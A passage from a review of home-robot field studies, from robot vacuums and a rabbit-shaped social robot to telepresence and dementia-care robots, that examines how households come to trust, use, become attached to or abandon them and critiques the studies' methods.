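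Fink concludes that the two big hurdles were people's lack of trust in the robot to work while they were away and their unwillingness to alter their homes for it. The study didn't measure trust, so the first conclusion is an interpretation of interviews. It fits the mother who disliked surprises, but people could also have stayed in to watch out of curiosity, or because they wanted a quick clean of one spot.

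The choice of rooms is clearer evidence of how people weighed the risks. The bathroom accounted for 35% of the recorded sessions with the ordinary vacuum cleaner but only 2% of the robot's runs. People explained that the floor might be wet and that water could damage the robot, a sensible worry because water had disabled one of the Atlanta robots. The retired woman kept the robot off her Persian carpets to protect them. In both cases, people's reliance on the robot depended on the damage a mistake could do, and they could make these choices without thinking it cleaned badly.

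### A robot called Elvis

The Lausanne study contradicts the Atlanta findings most sharply on how people treated the robot socially. Only one of the nine households named its Roomba, against 13 of 30 within two weeks in Atlanta. The woman who called hers Elvis said she did so mostly for fun. The researchers saw nobody decorate the robot. Children fetched crumbs for it and gave their stuffed animals rides on it, but they soon stopped helping, and the robot did not draw new people into the cleaning for long. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated the social impact of such robots, except on children and on the retired woman, who told them several times that the robot was a companion.

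Culture is an obvious but weak explanation, though it was one reason the team repeated the study in Europe. The nine households are unlikely to have shared a Swiss attitude to machines. Judging by the origins the researchers list, five had no Swiss member. Those five were French, Austrian, German, Danish and Swedish-American. Elvis belonged to a British woman and her Swiss partner.

The small sample explains more. If households in Lausanne were as likely to name their robot as those in Atlanta were in the first two weeks, a group of nine would still produce one name or none about one time in 20. At the 23% naming rate that Sung and colleagues found in their survey of American owners, this would happen about a third of the time, so the Swiss result is unremarkable. Atlanta may be the unusual case, because the decorating kits and the checklist there could have encouraged naming.

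The effect of recruitment is harder to assess. Both studies gave away robots to people who were willing to have one, so neither sample was indifferent to robots. The Swiss team sought a range of households and recruited several people who described themselves as sceptical or not much interested in technology. Including them could have reduced the number of robots that were given names, but the couple who named theirs Elvis were among those who said they were not much into technology.

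People may have felt more attached to their robots than they said in the interviews. The researchers questioned each household as a group, and an adult may not want to admit in front of the family to chatting with a vacuum cleaner. The retired woman, who had no family listening, hesitated before saying that she felt attached to her robot. Fink also discusses researcher Leila Takayama's distinction between how people respond to a machine in the moment and what they say about it on reflection. Someone may talk to a robot as it passes and later sincerely deny treating it as alive. The study's records are also not quite consistent, since Fink's slides list personalising the robot among the things people did with it, without saying how many did so.

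The researchers included a rating scale for emotional attachment but had to discard the answers because the two interviewers had explained "attachment" differently. One described it as an emotional bond, and the other as a practical attachment to what the robot did.

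## Social robots that families stopped using, and some they kept

A social robot's work is harder to judge than a robot vacuum's, which people can check by looking at the floor. Researchers in the Netherlands placed 70 social robots in homes for up to six months and found that people's opinion of them fell at first and later rose. But many of the people they interviewed had dropped out by the end, and those who disliked the robot were probably the most likely to leave. Later studies followed smaller groups more closely. In some, people stopped using a robot they were still fond of, and one woman kept using a robot she had already rejected.

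### A rabbit in the living room

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) reports on all 70 robots, using questionnaires and interviews from six points in time. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2018), by the same researchers, describes the robot and the interviews. The study ran from October 2012 to May 2013. The robot was a Karotz, a rabbit-shaped device 30 centimetres high, with a light in its belly and moving ears. It stayed where people put it, took voice commands and was always connected to the internet.

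The researchers installed the same basic programs on every rabbit, so that it could read out the news and local weather, play the owner's favourite radio stations and give personal reminders. It also spoke phrases at random, which the researchers hoped would make it seem more autonomous and alive. People could add other programs. The rabbit did not speak Dutch, so participants needed some English or German.

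Twenty-one participants, each representing a household, agreed to be interviewed at home. They lived alone, as couples, in families with children or in student dorms. All but one kept the rabbit in the living room. The interviewers asked what was good and bad about it, how often people used it, whether they meant to keep using it, and whether it felt like company. They did not ask about trust, so this is another study of acceptance and use.

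The rabbit's tasks also required little trust. Asking it for the weather carried almost no risk. Some people took slightly more risk by using it as an alarm clock or letting it remind them to put out the rubbish or catch a bus.

The published quotations give only the speaker's sex, age and household, but a few seem to come from the same person, a 31-year-old man living alone. Before the rabbit came, he hoped it would tell him things he normally looked up on a computer, so that he could stay in his chair. In an early interview he complained that it made noise at night, and said he had learned how to silence it. At six months, he was using its camera from work to check that all was well at home. If these were all the same man, he came to rely on the rabbit for something he had not mentioned at the start.

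A 27-year-old woman living with her spouse first described the robot as a tool, something like a media player. At six months, a woman of the same age and household type said she would regret it if she "did not have him anymore". These comments may show growing attachment, but the word "him" adds little evidence of it. Dutch speakers use "he" for many ordinary objects, so if the interview was in Dutch, the pronoun may only reflect the grammar.

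### Ratings that fell and then rose

De Graaf and colleagues attribute the later rise in people's evaluations to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar. The average could also have risen because unhappy users left, even if nobody changed their mind.

If 14 people always rate a robot 3 on a seven-point scale and seven others always rate it 5, the average is about 3.7. If the 14 leave, the average rises to 5. The interview group shrank by the same number, from 21 people before the robot arrived to seven at six months. De Graaf and colleagues noticed this effect in the interviews. They write that at two months, the people who had rejected the robot had left the study, and those who remained were more positive about its benefits.

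However, dropout cannot explain the early fall. When dissatisfied people leave, the average goes up, so the true fall was probably at least as large as the one the researchers saw. The most likely cause is disappointment. The researchers describe a gap between what people expected and what this rather limited robot could do, and they attribute some of the dropout to that gap.

The researchers may have adjusted their questionnaire results for dropout, since their references include a statistical method for studies that lose participants. But such methods depend on assumptions about how the missing people would have answered, so they cannot show whether someone who gave up on the rabbit after three weeks would have warmed to it over six months.

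*Sharing a life with Harvey*, an earlier study led by de Graaf, gives some independent support to the familiarity explanation. Older people had a social robot at home for three ten-day periods, and greater familiarity went with higher ratings of its usefulness, intelligence and sociability. In the Swiss vacuum study, by contrast, which kept collecting ratings from people who had rejected the robot, the average rating for usefulness fell. If familiarity alone made people value a robot more, the Roomba's ratings should have risen too, although a vacuum cleaner and a talking rabbit are different products.

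By the sixth month, those still taking part had also spent a good deal of time adjusting the rabbit's programs and settings to suit them. Some had added greetings, while others had cut its social features to a minimum. They may have rated it higher because these changes made it a better robot for their purposes. For some, though, the rabbit became less interesting as they got to know it. One 22-year-old woman in a student dorm said at six months that she had seen most of the programs, and that the rabbit was like a toy that becomes boring.

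The fall is therefore better supported than the rise. The rise probably describes people who found a use for the rabbit, so it is a poor predictor of what will happen in a household that is disappointed after two weeks and deciding whether to keep using it.

### Six phases of acceptance

De Graaf and colleagues divide acceptance into six phases. They based these on two older theories, one about how households give meaning to new technology and one about how innovations spread, and on findings from earlier home studies, including the four stages of the Atlanta vacuum study. They then timed their interviews to match the phases and coded 1,663 remarks from them.

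| Phase | Time of interview | People interviewed | Most common subject (share of remarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 2 weeks before arrival | 21 | imagining life with the robot (36%) |
| Encounter | day of arrival | 21 | possible benefits (19%) |
| Adoption | 2 weeks after | 18 | exploring what it can do (21%) |
| Adaptation | 1 month after | 17 | exploring what it can do (15%) |
| Integration | 2 months after | 13 | being used to it (21%) |
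| Identification | 6 months after | 7 | being used to it (22%) |

In this scheme, adoption is only the decision to start using a device. Acceptance is the whole process, which ends, if all goes well, with the device as a normal part of the person's life.

People need different things to move on from each phase. At the first encounter, they compare the robot with what they had imagined, and a large gap is an early sign that they will go no further. During adoption, they have to get it working and still believe it will be worth the trouble. One 55-year-old woman had not yet managed to hear the weather forecast. At two weeks, people still reported failed attempts, but by then the cause was mostly the robot rather than their own inexperience.

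In the adaptation phase, people fit the robot to their home and habits, then either confirm their first decision or reverse it. People who can adjust a device to suit themselves are more likely to keep it. Integration requires a routine, such as playing the radio in the morning or checking the forecast at a set time, and people stop noticing the robot when they aren't using it. In the last phase, the robot becomes a personal object that its owner is attached to and that reflects who they are.

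Most of the interviewees who remained at six months had not fully reached that last phase. They talked much more about being used to the rabbit than about being attached to it, although the share of remarks about attachment rose from 2% at two months to 8% at six. Only seven people were left by then, and 8% is about 16 remarks, so a couple of owners could have made most of them.

De Graaf and colleagues conclude that the framework holds, because people mostly talked about experiences that fit the phase they were expected to be in. But the interviewers chose some questions to suit the phase, such as what a regular day with the robot looked like, and this probably produced part of the match. The people still being interviewed at six months were also the most likely to have a regular day with the robot. The researchers present the phases as analytic concepts that can overlap, repeat or come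 in a different order, and the phases are more useful for describing what people deal with than for predicting when.

The robot's novelty wore off after about two months, but most participants had not yet settled into regular use. De Graaf and colleagues therefore treat the end of novelty and the start of habit as separate processes. They cite research in which a new behaviour took 66 days on average to become habitual, with a range from 18 days for drinking a daily glass of water to 254 for doing 50 push-ups after morning coffee. A household may thus have weeks when the robot is no longer exciting but not yet a habit, and has to be worth using for its own sake.

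### Why people stopped

Of the 21 people interviewed at the start, three missed the interview two weeks after the rabbit arrived. Four missed the one at one month, eight at two months and 14 at six months. A missed interview doesn't prove that someone had stopped using the robot. But participants could keep the rabbit only if they took part in both the questionnaires and the interviews, so those who left early presumably gave up a free robot.

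*Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017) examines why people refused or abandoned the robot across all 70 placements. It concludes that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over in the short term. To keep them in the longer term, it has to be functionally relevant, meaning that it does something they need done. *Machine Learning and Social Robotics for Detecting Early Signs of Dementia* (2017) summarises the results slightly differently, giving lack of enjoyment and lack of perceived usefulness as the main reasons people stopped, regardless of age, in a group aged 8 to 77.

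The interviews fit the idea that difficulty matters early. On the day the rabbit arrived and two weeks later, 9% of people's remarks were about trial and error. That fell to 3% at one and two months, and to almost none at six months. By then, the people who had struggled with the rabbit had either learned how it worked or dropped out.

The remaining users' answers fit less well with the idea that people keep a robot because it is useful. At six months, most of those who still talked about the rabbit's benefits said they valued its sociability more than its utility, which surprised the researchers. Both findings could hold if people stop using a robot that does nothing for them, and those who continue come to enjoy its company. De Graaf's doctoral thesis *Living with robots* calls usefulness a requisite for acceptance. It also reports that people at first denied they could ever have a relationship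 with a robot, but some acknowledged one after living with it. Alternatively, the seven who kept using the rabbit may have been unusual in liking talking rabbits from the beginning.

"Not useful" may also reflect a loss of trust. Someone whose rabbit announces the bus on most days but not all still has to watch the clock, so the reminder saves them nothing, and they could truthfully say on a questionnaire that the robot was not useful. Some of the rabbit's programs did not seem to work at all. The list of reasons doesn't distinguish a robot that did an unwanted job well from one that did a wanted job unreliably, although the first would need a different job and the second would need repairing.

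De Graaf and colleagues also say that a robot should be socially predictable to win people over early. The random phrases may have worked against this, because a device that speaks at unexpected moments seems more alive but is harder for its owner to predict.

Children lose interest faster. The University of Amsterdam's *social robots and children* (2022) describes research by De Jong, who asked 321 children to take a social robot home for eight weeks and use it as much or as little as they liked. The robot recorded its own use. Most children used it for the first two weeks, then use fell rapidly. Nearly 30% used it consistently for all eight weeks, while most of the others stopped or took it out every few weeks. The robot's usefulness and ease of use did not affect whether children were willing to adopt it. This is consistent with the Dutch reasons for stopping, because a child may accept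 a robot out of general enthusiasm for robots and drop it for a different reason.

How long interest lasts seems to depend on what the robot is used for. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) plots a fairly typical family's daily use of a robot that offered educational activities as well as jokes and dances. Use fell overall as the novelty wore off, but use of the educational activities declined less than use of the entertainment. The researchers think the jokes and dances still helped children connect with the robot and build a routine. In this family, the child started most of the sessions, with occasional reminders from the parents, so the activities did not last merely because adults insisted on them.

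### A robot that other people drive

Averages from 70 or 321 homes don't show how differently people come to accept or reject a robot. In *Temporal Progression of Four Older Adults through Technology Acceptance Phases*, Baggett, Simecek and colleagues (2024) followed four people in the United States who each had a telepresence robot at home for seven months. The robot, a Double 3, is a video screen on a two-wheeled base. A friend or relative elsewhere drives it around the house, sees through its cameras and talks through it. Controlling a robot from another place in this way is called teleoperation.

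Once a month, a researcher visited while the participant and a friend or relative spent about 20 minutes doing something together through the robot, such as cooking or playing a board game. The researcher then interviewed the participant alone, and participants were paid $75 for each interview. Between visits, they could use the robot as they pleased. Baggett and colleagues chose the four participants from a group of seven because their experience with technology varied. The researchers asked about use, social connection and the robot's good and bad points, but did not measure trust.

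Sasha, who was 63, became the most attached to the robot. At first she struggled with the controls and found it scary when the robot moved. Later, her grandchildren drove it around her house to play hide and seek. She named it Bob and described it as part of the family, and her husband was a little jealous. She was sad when the researcher took it apart to remove it. Sasha said she was attached to it because it had helped her build a connection with her daughter, so some of her affection for Bob may have been pleasure in seeing more of her family. She used it less at times, but only because she had to work more.

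Kelly, aged 70, played board games and did crafts with a friend through the robot. She kept looking for new uses and would have liked to keep it, but she saw it as a "non-living thing". She had accepted the robot about as fully as Sasha had, but did not share Sasha's affection for it.

Jessica, aged 75, had hoped for something like a smart tablet that would follow her around and hold up her recipes while she cooked. The robot she got took up space and blocked an electric outlet, and within the first hour she saw no particular function for it. She also came to believe that the researchers had put her in a separate group that was not allowed to use the robot without them. They tried to correct this belief but failed. By the third month she was mostly talking about not using the robot. She still used it in the monthly sessions, for which she was paid, and enjoyed the book club she held in them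 with a friend. A log would have shown one call a month to the end, although she had decided long before then that she would not pay for such a robot.

It is unclear whether Jessica ever distrusted the robot. She complained that it disconnected a lot and had wonky controls, which are reasons to doubt it would work. But it also bothered her that the friend who called had more control over it than she did. Better software would fix the dropped calls without giving her more control.

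David, an 84-year-old widower who had worked with robots in the 1980s, had trouble controlling when his niece could call in through his robot. Owners are advised to send callers a code that works once and expires after 24 hours, but David's niece had his username and password, so she could connect whenever she liked. One day she appeared on the robot unannounced when he was not presentable. Afterwards they agreed on times when she could call. David remarked that people could use the robot against its owner, but he kept using it and thought it had great potential.

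The owner of a teleoperated robot has to trust both the machine and whoever is driving it. The unannounced visit showed David that he had given somebody more access than he meant to, though it gave him no reason to think the robot worked badly. The agreed hours dealt with the problem and let him keep the robot, but they depended on his niece keeping to them, since she apparently still had the password. Sending her single-use codes would have been safer but more trouble.

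Baggett and colleagues sorted the interviews by de Graaf's phases, but the phases did not appear in de Graaf's order. All four participants reached the last phase, identification, before their talk about integration peaked. This is partly because eight kinds of remark counted towards identification, including any mention of the robot's benefits or disadvantages, while the other phases had between one and four each. At five months, 55% of Jessica's remarks fell under identification, mostly because she was listing what was wrong with the robot. The scheme does not measure attachment, since it can place her in the final phase of acceptance after she has rejected the robot. The researchers acknowledge that the numbers of categories are uneven and call for standard questions.

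### Usage logs and guilt

*Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2022) combined usage logs with older adults' own accounts of living with a social robot. Participants kept the robot at home for at least a month, and some for as long as a year. The researchers met with them after one month to discuss their experience. People's use of the robot depended on whether it met their expectations, on its persona, on its movement and unprompted interactions, and on feelings of guilt.

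Guilt makes it harder to infer trust from use. A person who feels bad about ignoring a robot may talk to it every morning without enjoying it or expecting help. Another may avoid the room it is in. Some owners in the Atlanta and Swiss vacuum studies felt similar guilt. Robots that start conversations probably make the guilt worse, because their owners have to actively ignore them.

In the session, people described their first month with the robot, when the novelty effect is usually still present, but some of them kept it for 11 more months. The session came too early to explain a drop in use in the fifth month, for example. A short phone call whenever a person's use changed sharply would provide much of the missing information, though it might also make them feel guiltier.

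### When use, trust and attachment end separately

A household has abandoned a robot when it stops using the robot for good, even if the machine stays on a shelf. Household members may lose their trust in the robot or their attachment to it before, when or after they stop using it, or they may never lose either. Researchers who record only one of these changes tend to assume that the others happened too.

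Georgia took part in *Co-STAR* (2026), a one-week home study of a robot that leads mental exercises designed for people with dementia, and stopped using the robot for reasons unrelated to it. She found it easy to use and was keen to keep it, partly because she had recently lost a close friend who had dementia. She completed only one session, of about 65 minutes, so a usage log alone would not distinguish her from someone who tried the robot once and hated it. Her grandchildren were visiting, and she had just moved house and still had belongings at the old one. She had expected to have the robot for a month, and asked for it back once the children had returned to school.

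Trust can fall while people go on using a robot. In *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, 14 people aged 66 to 88 who lived alone in and around Winnipeg spent 48 hours with a robot that prompted them to reflect on their lives but did not process their answers. All 14 completed the two days, with a median of seven sessions each. Afterwards, they were less willing to trust robots to give advice, by an average of one point on the rating scale. A fall that large would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Their anxiety about robots also fell by about half a point.

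So these people became less afraid of robots and less trusting of them in the same two days. The combination makes sense, because they had learned that the machine would not harm them and that it had little to offer as an adviser. This robot ignored the content of their answers, so lower trust in its advice was better calibrated. But the study's questions were about robots in general, and it would be a mistake to apply that judgment to robots that do listen. The study had no comparison group, and two days is too short to show whether the change lasted.

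Families can stay attached to a robot for years after they stop using it. In 2021, 20 families with a child aged three to six hosted a robot reading companion for several months. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) interviewed 19 of these families again in 2025, when the children were seven to ten and had outgrown the robot's lessons. Eighteen still had the robot. Many continued to charge it and switch it on, to play music or have it around. Others kept it as a memento of the child's early years, or passed it on with a small ceremony, as if it were retiring.

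According to Zhao and McEwen, families kept the robot because they were emotionally attached to it, valued it as a souvenir or had found new uses for it. Trust hardly matters to a family that keeps the robot only as a souvenir, because nothing depends on how well it works. A family that uses it to play music in a child's room still has some reason to care whether it behaves as expected and whether its microphone is on.

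Keeping a robot is weak evidence of affection, even when 18 out of 19 families do it. Leaving one on a shelf takes no effort, and Zhao and McEwen mention other possible motives, such as not wanting to throw away a working device or thinking that it might be useful again. Some researchers do treat keeping as the outcome that matters. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* compares people who decided after four months to keep a companion robot with people who returned it. Returning a robot takes some effort, so it is probably better evidence of how people feel about it than keeping one is. It would have helped if the interviewers in the reading robot study had asked each family, for comparison, how many of the child's other toys from 2021 were still in the house.

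## Care robots in the homes of older and disabled people

A care robot can do more harm than a talking rabbit that gets the weather wrong, because it moves among people who fall easily, handles their belongings and reminds them to take medicine. Its users also have fewer alternatives. Someone who gives up on a robot vacuum can use an ordinary one, but someone who can't bend to pick up a dropped telephone may have to leave it on the floor until a visitor comes. Some users are also less able to notice a failure. A man who needs reminders because his memory is poor probably won't notice when one doesn't arrive.

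Faults can also last longer in a private home. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* that care homes usually have staff on site who can learn to reset a robot. In private homes, relatives often set up and troubleshoot the robot, and their visits may be far apart.

### Hobbit in 18 homes

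Between April and August 2015, a European research team lent five robots called Hobbit to 18 older people in Austria, Sweden and Greece for about three weeks each. Bajones's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), describes the trials as the first to put an autonomous robot that could handle objects into older people's homes for several weeks.

The Hobbit robot was 125 centimetres tall and had wheels, one arm, a touchscreen and a head with two screens for eyes. Its main purpose was to prevent and detect falls. It was supposed to clear objects off the floor, notice if someone was lying there and call for help. It could also fetch things it had learned to recognise, give reminders, play music and lead exercises. The users, 16 women and two men aged 75 to 90, all lived alone, and all had fallen in the past two years or worried about falling. After an introduction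 of two to four days, they could use the robot as they liked.

The team turned down homes with stairs, high doorsteps, fixed carpets or free-roaming pets. Some participants also had to put away rugs, mirrors and cables for the three weeks. These homes were therefore easier for Hobbit to operate in than most.

The trials measured usability and acceptance. Questionnaires covered people's attitudes to robots, their fear of falling, their confidence in coping with problems and their attachment to Hobbit. A few questions were about the robot's reliability, but none of the questionnaires was a trust scale.

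The robots were in use for 268 days in all. Bajones reports on how many of those days each function worked:

| Function | Days fully working | Days partly working | Days not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on command | 208 | 39 | 21 |
| Coming when called | 192 | 48 | 28 |
| Going to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
| Emergency help | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Following the user | 40 | 31 | 197 |
| Reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
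| Picking up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |

Hobbit drove around fairly well but handled objects poorly, and fetching did not fully work on any day. Yet its ability to pick things up had impressed people beforehand. *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* (Vincze, Bajones and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 113 older people in which 86% of those who answered wanted a robot that could pick things up from the floor. It also reports that people's usual scepticism about Hobbit went away once they saw it do this. Anyone who relied on Hobbit's arm because of that demonstration would have been let down on most days.

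After three weeks of use, people judged each function separately, which Lee and See call high functional specificity, and their judgments were mostly accurate. Sixteen of the 18 said that calling the robot worked well, but only one said that picking things up did, and nine said it worked badly. People judged reminders less accurately. Six thought they worked well and three thought they worked badly, although they fully worked on only 18 days. Perhaps some people did not notice when a reminder failed to come.

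How often people used a function was a poor guide to what they thought of it. One Austrian user gave the pick-up command 272 times, but 250 of those attempts ended in cancellation. Many participants felt obliged to try the robot's functions every day because they were in a trial.

#### Safe to live with, but no help after a fall

Stopping was among the more reliable functions, but it failed completely on 21 days. A failure to stop matters more than a failure to play music, because an owner who can always stop a robot can often end a mistake before it does damage. One participant complained that in the first week Hobbit had driven around after being sent to take a break. This person did not consider the robot safe to live with, and added that someone lying on the floor could not reach its emergency button.

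Everyone else thought Hobbit was safe to have at home, but nobody said it made them feel safer. They seem to have trusted the robot not to hurt them without trusting it to help them if they fell.

Hobbit's emergency function gave users little reason to trust it. The robot raised 555 alarms by itself, roughly two for each day of use, and users set off another 94, but there was no actual emergency in any of the homes. Some of the robot's false alarms went off during exercises it led, because it mistook people's arm movements for the crossed-hands signal for help. An alarm could also end a game halfway through.

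People could learn from these alarms that Hobbit was oversensitive, but not whether it would notice a real fall. A longer trial would have helped only a little, because a person may go a year without falling. A household would learn more from a staged test, with a healthy relative lying on the floor, than from months of ordinary use.

#### Help from the research team

Each user could phone one contact person at any hour, and engineers visited to repair the hardware. Excluding the introductory days, the robots were switched off for 75 days, or more than one day in five. This is only a rough guide to how often staff had to step in, because a robot could be off for other reasons and staff also dealt with problems while it was running.

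Many users said that frequent contact with the team gave them the confidence to try the robot, so some of the apparent trust in Hobbit was probably trust in the people who answered the phone.

Users also had trouble working out what had gone wrong. When Hobbit didn't respond to a command, some didn't know whether they or the robot had made the mistake. People asked it to fetch objects they had never taught it to recognise, and reported faults that were really the result of one function blocking another. When Hobbit left its charging station on its own, they often didn't know why and cancelled whatever it was about to do. If it had announced its purpose before setting off, they could have better judged whether to let it continue.

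#### How the ratings changed

*Results of Field Trials with a Mobile Service Robot for Older Adults*, the team's journal paper by Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues, covers 16 of the households. The ratings in the thesis also come from 16 users, who gave them before the trial, at about day 11, at the end and a week later.

One set of questions, scored out of 15, measured negative attitudes to emotions in dealing with robots. The median rose from 9 before the trial to 10.5 at day 11 and 11 a week after the robot had gone. Ten people became more negative and two more positive. Differences this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Bajones concludes that the trial made older users insecure and anxious, but the evidence is weak. The questions covered only one kind of attitude, and there was no clear change in attitudes to interacting with robots or to their influence in society, in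 fear of falling, or in confidence in coping with problems.

Attachment fell more clearly. Before Hobbit arrived, people expected it to support them and to be something like a friend or a pet. By day 11 they tended to disagree that it did or was either, although they still felt that they often supported the robot. The researchers then switched it to a friendlier mode that used people's names and offered to return favours. People liked hearing their names but found the offers so annoying that the team cut them back, and the ratings did not improve. One user found Hobbit "interesting and amusing" but did not want "to live with him forever."

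### A robot called Robbie

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a couple who rely far more heavily on a care robot. Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59, live in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They had struggled to find enough home carers, so she wrote to Momotaz Begum, a robotics professor at the nearby University of New Hampshire (UNH), to ask about robotic dogs.

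Instead they got a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper that sells for nearly $30,000. Robbie, as they named it, spends much of the day at a charging station between the kitchen and the bedroom, and comes out several times a day to prompt Brian to exercise, eat, drink or take his medicine. If he agrees to exercise, its screen plays a workout video. It reminds him to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. The couple keep the full list of prompts on the wall so they can see what the robot is supposed to do, which Hobbit's users often couldn't work out.

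Brenda used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave her husband for long. Now she goes shopping or plays mahjong while he stays with the robot. "Robbie's gonna take care of him," she said. O'Brien did not measure trust, but Brenda's outings are strong evidence that she relies on the robot, and they seem to reflect trust as well. It is harder to tell whether her trust matches what the robot can do. Reminding someone to drink is a much smaller job than taking care of him, and the story does not include how often prompts were missed or what the robot does when something goes wrong.

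Robbie's looks bothered people less than the researchers had expected. The team had asked groups of older adults in memory-care units what kind of robot they would like at home, and many wanted something like a pet. They said the Stretch looked like a coat hanger. Begum told O'Brien the team had learned over time that looks don't matter. Aaron Edsinger, the head of Hello Robot, which makes the Stretch, said that a humanoid would set people's expectations too high.

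Edsinger's explanation fits the Swiss vacuum study, in which the households that expected the most from the robot ended up rejecting it. A simpler explanation may be that people in a focus group have little to judge except a robot's appearance, while the Marquises could judge Robbie by whether Brian had eaten lunch. But Begum and Edsinger both have a stake in the plain design, and nobody has compared it with a pet-like robot that does the same jobs.

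#### The laboratory behind the robot

The university's home trials began before O'Brien's story. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes pilots with five families, each lasting about six months. The robots run autonomously, unlike some commercial home robots that remote workers partly operate, but graduate students maintain them. Begum said then that general-purpose AI was not ready for robots that serve people directly, so the team built each family's program around that family's needs. One robot suggested a walk when the temperature rose above 65 degrees Fahrenheit. Another household needed an alert when a man recovering from a hip fracture tried to get out of bed at night.

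The laboratory's paper, *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging*, explains that the aim was to develop the robot together with people with dementia and their carers, not to evaluate its feasibility in the usual way. With help from Hello Robot's engineers, the team extensively changed the system as families used it. This is a sensible way to build a care robot, but it makes trust harder to study. If a carer trusts the robot more in the sixth month than in the first, she may have grown used to it, or the engineers may have fixed what bothered her.

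*Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs, 2026), an undergraduate thesis from the same project, is based on interviews with two of the couples. Both wanted help with taking medicine. One also wanted prompts for walks and exercise, while the other wanted the person with dementia to take out the rubbish and use the microwave and coffee machine alone. If motion sensors detected that he had stood at the microwave long enough to suggest he was confused, the robot drove over and played a video showing him what to do.

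Both couples made progress towards their goals, and Downs concludes that the robot made the carers feel less burdened, although it could not do as much as a human carer. One carer found it rewarding to watch her partner manage things himself. The interviews covered trust, but the main findings are about burden and independence. There were only two couples, both volunteers, so their results cannot be generalised to other families. The student's adviser was also one of the project's leaders.

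In September, UNH (2026) called the home testing a success and said the robot let participants go on being cared for at home, but the university was judging its own robot. The team's planned larger randomised trial would be a better test, especially if the researchers recorded failures as carefully as the Hobbit team did.

### Teaching a robot over three visits

Carers may eventually have to teach robots themselves, because graduate students can't write a new program for every family that buys one. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, August 2026) describes a plan for studying this. The participants will be people with no background in robotics or computer science who care for older adults, either professionally or as relatives, friends or neighbours. They will teach two robot arms household tasks by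 guiding the arms through the movements by hand.

The teaching will take place in the Aware Home, a research house at the Georgia Institute of Technology. One group will visit three times. On the first visit, they'll practise breaking tasks into smaller skills and watch videos of an expert doing the same. On the second, they'll teach the robot set tasks. They'll get automated feedback from an AI model on whether their list of skills covers the task, and they'll be able to watch the robot repeat what it has learned, either for real or in augmented reality. On the third visit, they'll choose their own tasks. The other group will skip the first visit.

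Moorman and colleagues plan to measure trust with the 12-item checklist that tends to produce favourable answers, along with scales of usability, acceptance and workload. They will also compare people's estimates of the robot's performance with its actual performance. If someone thinks it completes 85% of a task and it completes 60%, the gap is 25 points. This gap is close to a direct measure of calibration and should be more informative than the trust score alone. But the researchers ignore its direction, so a guess of 35% would get the same score. Overestimating a robot that handles hot drinks is more dangerous than underestimating it, so the two errors would be worth reporting separately.

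Nobody yet knows whether trust will follow the robot's improvement, because the researchers had not recruited participants when they published the plan. Their main comparison, between people with and without the first visit, would not answer this question. To find out, they would have to ask about trust at every visit and check whether each person's answers rose and fell with the robot's performance.

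A mistake means something different when a robot can learn. The Atlanta households were wrong to think that their Roombas were learning from early accidents, but a carer who has just corrected a learning robot's grip has good reason to expect it to drop fewer cups tomorrow. If it does drop one, she may also wonder whether she taught it badly.

### Who notices a failure

Suppose a robot reminds a man at eight to take his tablets. He says yes but forgets. His wife comes home at noon and finds the tablets still in the box. The laboratory's log shows that the robot gave the reminder on time and got an answer, so the engineers have reason to trust the robot even though his wife has reason to doubt it. The man may not know that anything went wrong.

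An early plan for the New Hampshire robot tried to solve part of this problem. According to UNH, the robot would repeat a medicine reminder and, if the patient still hadn't taken the medicine after a few attempts, alert a carer elsewhere. The carer would then hear about failures that she would otherwise have discovered hours later. But this works only if the robot can tell whether the patient has taken the medicine.

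In the Hobbit trials, when someone reached for the touchscreen, the robot often took the movement as a signal to come closer. The logs therefore made it look as if several users preferred to command the robot with gestures, and one Austrian user appeared to have made 744 of them. In interviews, people said that Hobbit mostly ignored their gestures. Without the interviews, the team might have put more work into a feature that people found useless.

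*Does assistive technology contribute to safety among home-dwelling older adults?* quotes a woman whose mother has dementia and owns an electronic medicine dispenser, a stove guard, an electronic calendar, an alarm pendant and a GPS tracker. Her mother still forgets her medicine, and the daughter says she feels safer at work when she knows someone has visited and checked. None of these devices is a robot, but a mobile robot that gave spoken reminders would have the same weakness if it couldn't check whether her mother had swallowed the tablets.

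The person who decides to rely on a care robot may not be the person it could harm. Lee and See's definition of trust assumes that the person who trusts is vulnerable. Brenda Marquis decides to rely on Robbie when she goes out, but Brian would be hurt if it failed. He seems happy with the arrangement and told O'Brien that the washing reminders had "set me free almost". Someone with more advanced dementia might be unable to say whether they were happy with it, and a carer's high trust score would then be little evidence of how that person felt.

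Carers and the people they care for can also disagree about a robot that works as intended. One participant in New Hampshire first welcomed a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, then found it intrusive because he already knew what to wear. He had no complaint about its reliability, and a relative worried about falls might still want him to have the reminder. Jing Wang, the nursing researcher on the team, told Sanborn that such choices should be made with the participant.

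Cameras cause a similar conflict. The team is looking into wearable sensors for families who do not want to be filmed, but the engineers would probably find it harder to tell why a prompt had failed if they had less video. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe the same tension between clinicians, who may want detailed data, and residents, who may want strict limits on it.

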